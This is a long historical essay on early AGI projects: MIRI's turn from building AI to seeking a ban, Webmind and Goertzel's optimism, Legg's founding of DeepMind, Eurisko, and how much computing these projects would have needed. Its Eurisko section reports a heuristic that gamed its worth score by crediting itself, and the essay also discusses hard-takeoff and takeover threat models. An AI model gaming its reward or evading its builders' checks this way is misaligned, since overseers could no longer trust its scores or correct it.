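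The 2004 plan was for a superintelligence to find out what humanity wanted and act on it. By 2017, MIRI planned only for an AGI that would give people time to work out what they wanted for themselves. MIRI said it chose the smaller goal because it expected alignment to be very hard, and harder with each ability added to the AGI.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the list described what the world would probably need, and that MIRI itself was "not trying to develop AGI". He was correcting people who had read the list as MIRI's plan for its own AGI. His position is very different from "'Someone' is us", but it is hard to say when the ambition ended. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembers staff discussing what a first AGI could do to stop the race, such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, but she isn't sure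 how far they saw this as a job for MIRI.

Meanwhile, MIRI had begun a new line of research in 2017 to find a way of building AI that people could understand and align, without the usual method of training a neural network through many small adjustments. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame the team, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. Part of the trouble was that the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left. All three beliefs changed together, and MIRI had no replacement plan. Its research leaders looked for one while some staff left, some tried to rescue the failed research and others moved to different experiments.

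### From building to banning

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute's first priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, followed by public communication and then research. MIRI had become even less hopeful about a technical solution. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

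But pessimism about alignment alone doesn't make a halt more achievable, and MIRI had long thought a halt was close to impossible. The public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed its mind. Politicians and ordinary people took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, so it came to think governments might do more than it had assumed. It still thought policy work would probably fail, but that it had a better chance than anything else MIRI could try. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at politics and should still devote substantial effort to research.

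Yudkowsky had by then called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title contradicts the 2004 plan. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the book's companion website, they argue that it makes no difference whether good or bad people win the race, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals they want it to have, and it wouldn't adopt its builders' values just because they built it. In 2004 Yudkowsky distrusted almost every team except his own, but he no longer makes that exception.

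Yudkowsky doesn't want the ban to last forever. MIRI would consider it a tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. He and Soares think that people at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans smarter and leave the problem to those smarter humans.

### Was it a bad bet at the time?

A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked which of the organisation's failures had been justifiable given what it knew at the time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, thinks the plan to build a Friendly AI was not justifiable.

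Dai argues that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, so he rejects the usual defence that it was worth a try because nobody could have known how hard alignment would be. A small team working quickly and in secret can't find all its own mistakes, and some of them may be of a kind that nobody has yet learned to recognise. The team therefore can't reach the confidence it would need to switch the AI on. The project is pointless if the team understands this and never switches the AI on, and reckless if it doesn't understand. MIRI would have had a harder problem than cryptographers do, and far fewer critics. Cryptographers publish their proofs of security, and rivals have every reason to attack them, yet some "provably secure" systems have turned out years later to rest on a false assumption.

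Dai also objected that the plan relied on Yudkowsky's controversial moral philosophy. He argued that it would have given a few people enormous power, which most of the world wouldn't have agreed to, and that it encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

Dai raised similar objections while the institute was still planning to build AGI. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai argued that a team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to so many philosophical problems. In 2004, Dai had suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to make humans more intelligent, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend now.

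Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Dai was arguing against a claim nobody had made. Byrnes had always understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but "every other possible plan is even worse", so listing its faults could not refute that case without a better alternative. Another commenter in the same discussion, who called their reply 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate, responded to Dai's alternative by arguing that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them might reach the same disaster sooner.

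An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose a design has twenty fatal hidden flaws, and the team has an independent 95% chance of catching each one. It catches all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so switching the AI on ends in disaster 64% of the time. Getting the risk down to 1% would require about a 99.95% chance of catching each flaw, which illustrates Dai's point. A 64% risk is an improvement if the only alternative is a careless rival with a 95% chance of disaster, but a bad gamble if the alternative is a long delay that leaves a 40% risk. Byrnes is right that the choice depends on this comparison, but MIRI's plan could also have made the alternatives worse, by drawing in rivals or taking attention away from a pause.

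There is little evidence for that last effect. The devil's advocate doubted that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI to an AGI, and thought its founders more likely expected MIRI to fail. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may have sped things up, but he could have done both without planning to build anything. In 2004, Dai had also wanted more publicity for the danger.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether building an AI had ever been MIRI's main plan. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, and he remembered them doing technical research, building a field and trying to improve the judgement of powerful people. Dai softened the post's wording in response. But most of Habryka's memories come from after the period Dai was criticising, and the video and the 2013 transcript support Dai's account of that period.

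MIRI's defenders can also point out that it gave up its main project in 2020. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with the institute, had argued in about 2011 that a main purpose of a small team was to have people who would stop if they couldn't show that a design was safe. Giving up the project speaks well of MIRI's honesty, but the work was visibly failing. Dai was worried about a design that seemed to work but had a flaw nobody on the team could see, and MIRI never got far enough to be in that position.

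## How did other AGI builders of the 1990s and 2000s judge the danger?

Around 2000, Webmind had millions of dollars from investors and a large staff already writing code for a thinking machine, both of which the Singularity Institute lacked. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, started the New York company in 1997 under the name Intelligenesis. They meant to build AGI and to support the company with simpler products until it was ready.

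Goertzel has never accepted that AGI will probably kill everyone, and he went on building it. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who worked for him at Webmind, thought it might well do so but co-founded DeepMind anyway.

### What Webmind built

Goertzel thought of a mind as many small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. His first program based on this theory, in 1994, did little before it ran out of memory. He saw the internet as a solution, because each computer on it could act as a neuron or a small brain region. He also hoped that a program that could read the internet, understand much of it and write back to it might turn the whole network into a "global brain", as he explained in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a history he wrote a week after the company closed.

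In the Webmind AI Engine, some agents found loose associations between ideas, much as a neural network does, and others used these associations to guide their reasoning. A process modelled on natural selection produced new concepts, which the reasoning agents then evaluated. A separate module handled feelings, goals and motivation.

The team first tried to have the system learn language from patterns in text, but this went badly, so they gave it rules written by linguists. By 2000 they had decided that the system would have to grow up like a child. "Baby Webmind" would live in a simulated world of files and data, and would understand people moving house by comparing the move to transferring a file between directories. The team hadn't got this part working when the company closed.

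At the start of 2001, all the modules ran together for the first time. The program had more than 750,000 lines of code and hundreds of settings that affected one another, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to start teaching it. Goertzel still called it three-quarters finished, and Webmind Inc. had scheduled its completion for mid-2002. He had thought his team was close to finishing in 1999, and again at the end of 2000.

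### Why it closed

Goertzel (2021) says in his curriculum vitae that he helped raise $21 million. Intelligenesis reported a staff of more than 50 in an April 1999 press release, and at one point it employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. According to Goertzel, the team working on the AI peaked at 50 people across four continents.

Few of Webmind's investors could judge whether the idea was sound. A partner at the first venture capital firm to back the company sold it to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". The pitch was that they would be rich if the machine worked, and otherwise could tell people they had been in on a really interesting swindle.

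Webmind's main early product predicted financial markets by reading the news. According to the trade journalist John Rogers, the idea was that firms will happily pay for anything that promises an edge. Webmind found that they wouldn't, because so many frauds and self-deceived experts were already offering market predictions. The company turned to software for searching and sorting documents, but the dot-com crash then took away many of its likely customers.

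In the summer of 2000, an overseas media company promised to invest in Webmind, but it pulled out after eight months of negotiation. According to Webmind, the company was already arranging to wire the money. Much of a replacement funding round fell through after a minor scandal involving one of the investors, and Webmind closed at the beginning of April 2001. Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and being slow to learn how to sell, and he admitted that a working thinking machine would have helped.

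Webmind closed for lack of money, so its closure doesn't count as a reassessment of the danger. Some of its AI staff carried on as the Real AI Institute because they felt they "had come too close to the end goal to give up".

### Yudkowsky asks Webmind to stop

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel says that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 and wanted the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety and how to make AGI good for everyone. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, the programming language he was designing for his own AGI. Goertzel thinks this contradicted his wish for Webmind to stop. When Goertzel retold the story to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), he added that Yudkowsky was less worried about extinction then, because he thought that only he knew how to build a superintelligence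 safely.

Goertzel was recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier. The detail about Flare fits the record, since Flare was the first step of the plan Yudkowsky published that January. The plea for safety fits less well, because Yudkowsky put speed ahead of caution in that plan, and the first sign of his work on default goals dates from September. Yudkowsky may have visited late in the year, or he may have trusted other people's designs less than his own from the start. Goertzel's dates are also a little unreliable. In the same essay he places his time as the Singularity Institute's head of research in the early 2000s, although he held that post in 2008 and left it in 2010.

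Webmind kept building until its money ran out, regardless of what Yudkowsky said. Yudkowsky had more success with an enthusiast for evolutionary algorithms, whom he doesn't name. An evolutionary algorithm makes many variants of a program, scores them on a measure of fitness, keeps the best and repeats. The enthusiast had hoped to reach AGI by finding the right measure, but a program can score well in ways its makers never intended.

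In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says he "sort-of-succeeded" in persuading this enthusiast, who then lamented having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky disliked the reaction because it made the speaker sound so important, and in 2002 he took care not to say the same about himself. He gives no name, date or project that could be checked, and he doesn't say whether the enthusiast stopped work.

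### Goertzel's case against the "Scary Idea"

After Webmind, Goertzel ran a company called Novamente, whose contract work ranged from virtual pets to language tools for US Army intelligence. OpenCog followed in 2008, and he is now building an AGI system called Hyperon. While at the Singularity Institute, he tried to reconcile his views with Yudkowsky's, but they mostly failed.

In October 2010, *what would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010) described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress towards AGI. That same month, Goertzel published a blog post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". He accepted that AGI might kill everyone, or cause what his friend Hugo de Garis, another AGI researcher, calls "Gigadeath", but he objected to the leap from there to the claim that it almost certainly will. Fifteen years later he answered *If Anyone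 Builds It, Everyone Dies* with much the same argument.

Goertzel's view of the danger depends largely on which minds people will build. He thinks builders will start from some version of human values and give the AI the job of serving at least some people. He has often heard that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans, which he thinks is probably true but irrelevant, because nobody picks minds at random. He told Shapira that a random child wouldn't love him either, but he raised his own children in a particular way.

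He also thinks intelligence and values tend to develop together. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant AI could want only paperclips. Goertzel grants that such a mind is possible in principle but calls the thesis misleading, because how likely each combination is matters more than whether it is possible. He says mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals do. He expects a mind that can rewrite itself to become more complex and more responsive to others, instead of pursuing one narrow goal forever.

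The other half of his case is about who builds and controls AGI. He thinks the riskiest period will come between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, when governments and companies compete to use roughly human-level systems for their own ends. Fear of AGI could make that period worse by driving the work into secrecy or giving a small elite control over it, so he wants open development with a great many owners.

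Others in the field were asking about ownership too. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a survey of participants at the AGI-09 conference, which Goertzel chaired in March 2009. The survey had separate questions on how likely the first AGI able to pass the Turing test was to have a negative social impact if it came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Yudkowsky thought an AGI's design mattered much more than who owned it.

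Goertzel's views have shifted in one respect. He told Shapira that he began working on AGI mostly out of curiosity, and gradually came to think that beneficial AGI might be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself with nuclear weapons or something worse. Good had raised this danger of not building in 1965, and Yudkowsky in 2000. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said "π percent", because he thinks nobody has a rational way to estimate it.

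### Replies to Goertzel

Goertzel has a mathematical argument that an AGI that starts out compassionate, and has the right architecture, will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. But he conceded in the 2026 debate that he has also tried to show that an AGI that starts out nasty would turn kind, and hasn't convinced himself. His optimism therefore depends on somebody getting the first AGI's values right, which is the alignment problem.

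Shapira suggested that this was hard. Goertzel compared it to raising a kind child, which he thought wasn't that hard, since his three adult children had turned out well. Shapira replied that nobody knows how much of a child's compassion is present from birth. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is inborn, and said the builders of an AGI would have to design its motivations in the right way before they started to raise it, which parents don't have to do.

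The argument about random minds has a similar gap. Builders choose an AI's training and tests, but they may not get the goal they intended. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI that covered the solar system in smiley faces had well-meaning builders. The comparison with reptiles doesn't help much either. Mammals feed and protect their young, and many live in groups, so their warmth may have more to do with how they live than with how clever they are. Octopuses are also clever, but they mostly live alone and aren't known for being kind.

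The two sides may disagree less than Goertzel's essay suggests. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. Goertzel doesn't think large language models will lead to AGI, and he says he is designing Hyperon for self-understanding and moral agency. Yudkowsky and Soares would need more support to extend their argument to such a system. But Goertzel would still have to show that Hyperon has these qualities, and he says his approach guarantees nothing.

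Shapira also asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that could speed up or slow down everyone's AI research. He said he would speed it up, because he expects to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government in any case. So his judgement about safety depends partly on how well he thinks his own project is going, and he has often been too hopeful about its progress.

Around 2007 he gave talks on how to reach human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try". He says, with some justification, that hardly anyone tried until ChatGPT came out, but a forecast with that condition is very hard to prove wrong. He now expects human-level AGI in 2029, give or take a few years, and a system far beyond human ability six to twelve months later.

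### Legg and the order of work

Not long after Webmind began, Legg, then working as a software engineer, read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind. Because of the forecast, he returned to university in 2003 for a PhD. His thesis was titled "Machine Super Intelligence". He and Goertzel also popularised the term AGI, which Legg came up with in 2002 without knowing that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

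In 2008, Legg argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness first and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and would take so long that somebody else would build the first AGI.

Yudkowsky answered that he was describing a single task. He wrote that "do the right thing" is not a module that somebody can add to an AI, but "it is the AI". He said he had found a handful of basic problems that looked certain to kill everyone, and that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. Legg replied that this made matters worse for Yudkowsky, because his small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. The group was therefore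 unlikely to finish first, and so to affect the future.

Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in reaching AGI faster without knowing that the result would be good. Legg said that if someone was going to switch on a superintelligence anyway, he would rather have one that "will only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because it was probably the only one that would matter.

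Nesov accepted part of this. He argued that people should use a design with a known 1% chance of working if the alternative is a 99.9% chance of doom, because it would raise their chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%. But he objected to doing some work on safety and hoping for the best. He thought safety was a very small target, and that an AI that missed it slightly would be as deadly as one whose builders had never aimed at it.

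Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that every other team's AI would be fatal. A team that solves Friendliness first has a 2% chance of winning the race and a 90% chance that its AI is safe if it wins, which gives humanity a 1.8% chance of survival. A team that follows Legg's approach, building first and working on safety along the way, has a 20% chance of winning. Humanity's chance is then 6% if that work makes the AI 30% likely to be safe, but only 0.2% if near misses are fatal and the AI is 1% likely to be safe. Legg's approach is better in the first case and much worse in the second. In 2008 nobody had a powerful AI on which to test safety methods, so both sides were guessing how likely such an AI was to be safe.

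### DeepMind

In an August 2009 blog post, quoted in *2009 shane legg funding safe agi*, Legg proposed an alternative to the Singularity Institute's approach. He thought the institute trusted only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system, and that betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" was almost certain to fail. He suggested an organisation like a venture capital firm, which would back several promising AGI teams, drop the ones that stalled and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

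This plan works only if people recognise serious progress and have enough time to act on it. Legg himself gave a reason to doubt the second condition in a talk to about 50 people in London on Halloween that year. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide. Legg expected that by the early 2020s researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward, and that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI. Groups with promising results would get access to supercomputers about a thousand times more powerful than the desktop machines of the time, and a superintelligence might suddenly appear. He also expected that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

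Legg had publicly forecast that the field might build a superintelligence before it knew how to make one safe. About a year later, in 2010, he founded DeepMind, a company to build AGI, with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, whom he had met the year before at University College London. Starting the company was consistent with what he told Nesov, but a successful new laboratory also gives other developers a reason to hurry.

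Legg still spoke candidly about the risk in a 2011 interview with LessWrong, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Asked about the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction, he put it at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI. He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even 5% is a remarkable figure from someone building the technology.

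At the end of 2011 he gave a fuller version of his forecast for human-level AGI, a log-normal distribution with a mode (the single most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not, is about 2027. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learnt basic vision, hearing, movement and language. No system clearly did all four by the end of 2019, so he was probably somewhat early on that step.

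By 2023 Legg was leading DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety, and he sounded more hopeful about it than he had on Halloween 2009. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the alignment problem by 2028. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said. He thought later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI systems to understand human values, and that many pessimists hadn't taken this into account.

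He has a point about understanding. Early researchers worried about how anyone could write down what people care about, and a language model can now learn a good deal of it from text. But an AI that understands human values won't necessarily act on them, as Yudkowsky concluded in 2002. Legg also said DeepMind was using fairly ordinary alignment methods for its first Gemini model, and might need "more interesting" ones a generation or two later.

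Legg gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2028 and a 30% chance that alignment would still be unsolved then. If the two are independent, the chance of having AGI by 2028 without a solution to alignment is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. The two outcomes are probably not independent. Fast progress would leave less time for safety research, which would raise the figure, but it would also give researchers better systems to experiment on, which might lower it.

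## Could any of the early projects have caused a catastrophe?

The early projects almost certainly could not have caused a catastrophe. The Singularity Institute never wrote its AI, Webmind's program ran too slowly for anyone to teach it, and a desktop computer of 2001 would have needed thousands of years to train even a weak modern language model. However deadly a working system would have been, the projects had almost no chance of building one, so the risk was close to zero. The builders may still have been reckless, because they thought they were much more likely to succeed.

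### What the projects had built

In August 2001 the Singularity Institute had design papers and the beginnings of Flare, its programming language. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed the next steps for GISAI, Yudkowsky's design for general intelligence and seed AI. First, each part of the AI had to work by itself. Then all the parts had to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, meaning the programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug the AI until it produced it.

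After that, the AI would need to form its own symbols. Yudkowsky's example was a symbol for "three billiard balls", then one for "three", and eventually one for "number", which he expected to be extremely difficult. He guessed that the AI could learn to play tic-tac-toe somewhere along the way. He also said he had left out quite a few steps that had to come before the first milestone.

Even so, he took the possibility of an early surprise seriously. By a "hard takeoff" he meant self-improvement that carries an AI well past human intelligence with little further human help. He thought this would probably come after the AI had reached a roughly human style of thinking, but he wanted safety planning to assume that it could begin in the earliest stage, because he couldn't be sure that an AI would need all the abilities that humans need to think. But any takeoff required a working program, and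 he didn't have one when he stopped in 2002.

Webmind had working software, but its products only sorted documents and made market predictions. Its AI Engine was too slow to teach. If faster computers had fixed that, the staff could have started Baby Webmind's first lessons, but they wouldn't have known whether it would ever learn anything harder.

### Eurisko

A better candidate is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat began at Stanford University in 1976. Yudkowsky called it the best existing seed AI, and in his 2001 milestones he assumed that heuristics (rules of thumb) like Eurisko's would improve one another in the background. Eurisko could change some of its own rules, and it beat people at a game Lenat had never played.

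Eurisko grew out of an earlier program called AM, the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 ideas from set theory and several hundred heuristics for finding new ones. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of divisors, it looked for numbers with very few of them and found the primes. After about 200 discoveries, it found little else of value. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. The heuristics were about sets, and AM had moved on to numbers. Lenat decided that his next program should find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

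Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes how it worked. Every concept is a form with labelled slots, which record what kind of thing it is, who created it and how useful it has been, on a scale of "Worth" from 0 to 1,000. The program repeats a loop:

1. Choose a topic, such as number theory or games.
2. Pick the most promising task on that topic's list, such as finding examples of a concept.
3. Find heuristics that might help with the task, and run them.
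4. Record what happened, and adjust the Worth of whatever helped or wasted time.

A heuristic is also a form with slots, so Eurisko could work on its heuristics in the same way. At first the results were terrible, because each heuristic was mostly one large block of code, and a blind change to such a block nearly always breaks it. Over several years, Lenat split the heuristics among many small slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce sensible rules.

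In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, with about 50 choices for each ship. Lenat typed in 146 game concepts, such as armour and energy guns, and Eurisko simulated some 10,000 battles. After each one it compared the two fleets, proposed rules to explain the result, and tested them by building new fleets. Eurisko lowered its "Worth" rating for energy guns from 500 to 100 because players could afford enough armour to stop them.

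Most of the other players brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships while destroying all of the enemy's. It won the tournament and won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Johnson reports that the organisers then threatened to end the tournament if Lenat won a third time, so he withdrew.

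Eurisko's fleets relied on loopholes in the 1981 rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat didn't think the program had learnt much about real naval design.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. Nobody else has measured the split, and some sceptics suspect that Eurisko did little more than run his simulations. But a complete beginner probably wouldn't have beaten the game's most devoted players two years running without some real ideas from the program.

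Eurisko did much worse with mathematics and its own code. In 500 hours on set theory and number theory, it considered 1,000 concepts and found 200 interesting ones, but no powerful new heuristics for either field. Letting it modify the code that controlled its main loop always led to bugs. It sped up some other parts of itself and exposed a small fault in the programming language it ran on, but most of its changes to its code were useless or harmful. After it discovered one of the language's basic data types, it could wreck its own environment by overwriting data of that type, and Lenat had trouble preventing this.

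Eurisko was nowhere near an intelligence explosion, because its changes to its own machinery were the changes most likely to fail. Faster hardware wouldn't have fixed that. By 1983, Lenat had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleet game. If his computer did a million operations a second, a 2001 desktop could have repeated all of it in about 80 minutes, but Lenat would still have had to go through the results about a hundred times.

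Lenat also had a small alignment problem with Eurisko. One heuristic reached a Worth score of nearly 999, and at first he couldn't see why. He eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's rules could change any safeguard Lenat added, so he finally locked a small part of the program against all changes. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the machine had made, and Eurisko happened to delete that one among the first.

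Lenat's program searched for heuristics that scored high on his measure of worth. The measure didn't quite match what he wanted, and one heuristic exploited the difference to get a high score. Yudkowsky later feared that a superintelligence might exploit a similar mismatch. Lenat's program was badly aligned but too weak to do harm, since a high score gave the heuristic no power over anything outside the program.

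### How fast were the computers?

A desktop computer in 2001 did roughly 10⁹ operations a second, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ in a year. The fastest supercomputer of 2001, ASCI White at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, did about 7.2 × 10¹² a second on the standard test, or 2.3 × 10²⁰ in a year.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on 32 Google TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Byrnes (2026) in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Each chip can do at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run can't have used more than about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. Few training runs get much more than half the maximum speed out of their chips, so 10²¹ is a reasonable estimate.

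The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though the estimate is imprecise. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, and also gives 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for GPT-1. The Astra figure is plausible, since it is about twice Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run the group knew of in mid-2026.

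| Training run | Operations | Time on a 2001 desktop | Time on ASCI White |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 570 years | 1 month |
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 10²¹ | 32,000 years | 4.4 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 670 million years | about 90,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | about 32 billion years | about 4 million years |

These times assume that the old machines had enough memory and never waited for data, so the real times would be longer. Some recent models need less computing than Astra. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic said most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Even 10²⁶ operations would take the desktop three billion years.

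Comparing computers with the brain is harder because nobody knows which of the brain's activities count as operations. In the late 1990s, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹⁴ operations a second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵, the desktop was a million times too slow and ASCI White about 140 times too slow. A brain working at that rate would perform 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years, which would take the desktop 20 million years.

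But this doesn't prove that AGI was impossible in 2001. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what AGI needs. The brain shows that this much computation is enough, but a better design might need much less.

### Could better algorithms have closed the gap?

Training GPT-2 took about 32,000 times as many operations as the desktop could do in a year, so the desktop's owner would have had to double the training method's efficiency about 15 times (2¹⁵ is roughly 32,000). Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Fifteen halvings at that rate take ten years, or 6 to 17½ years across the interval. A team that started in 2001 would have been able to train GPT-2 on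 a desktop in 2011, a year after Yudkowsky's deadline for a superintelligence. GPT-4 would have needed about 29 halvings, or nearly 20 years.

This estimate is far too favorable to a small team, because the rate comes from a large research field whose computers were getting bigger every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that matters. The work behind Epoch's rate implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues swapped out the newer components of a small modern language model and measured how much more computing it needed to do equally well. Most of the components each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

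They also trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer is the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that GPT models use. The LSTM is an older design, from the 1990s. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better level, which took more computing to reach, so its advantage grew with the amount of computing used.

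For small amounts of computing, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of less than 100-fold over those eleven years. Their estimates for larger models rely heavily on extrapolation, but the desktop's yearly total falls within the range they tested, which starts at 10¹⁶ operations. If a 100-fold gain takes eleven years, each doubling takes about 20 months and 15 doublings take 25 years, so the desktop would reach GPT-2 in about 2026.

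Karpathy's nanochat, a program from 2026, allows a more direct check. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at half speed the training takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even with the discoveries other people made in the seven years after GPT-2, the desktop would need over 1,000 years to do this training, and ASCI White would need about two months. Some of the improvement since GPT-2 also comes from carefully selected educational text, which nobody had assembled in 2001. Byrnes guesses that better data accounts for a factor of eight.

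So a team with today's methods and data and the fastest computer of 2001 might have made something like GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph and was no danger to humanity. By late 2010, the year Yudkowsky had set as his target, the lack of an algorithm was a bigger obstacle than the lack of hardware. In November of that year the fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-1A, did about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain.

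### Could a small project have found a shortcut?

Most of these figures are for neural networks that learn from text. Yudkowsky planned to build something else, and he thought a small team with the right idea could get ahead of the whole world.

Yudkowsky defended this view in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He inferred that a modest change in a mind's design can produce an enormous gain in ability. An AI that could make such changes to itself might therefore set off an intelligence explosion.

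Hanson pointed out that farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory took over the world. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, which spread as people copy them, sell them or change jobs. Hanson thought a project in a basement would therefore have to out-invent everyone else combined to take over the world. He also thought that a mind's power comes mostly from how much it knows, and that knowledge takes a long time to collect.

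Yudkowsky and Hanson both used Eurisko as evidence. Yudkowsky thought it had stalled because it lacked the deeper insight that lets people skip most of the bad options. Hanson agreed with Lenat's later view that it had too little knowledge. Lenat therefore started Cyc, a project in which people spent decades entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. We can't tell from one stalled program which explanation is right.

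The history of language models partly supports both sides. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. Yudkowsky's side can point out that these two big ideas mattered more than all the small ones. But the ideas mainly helped people with huge computers, and the models also needed an enormous amount of human writing, much as Hanson would have expected. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

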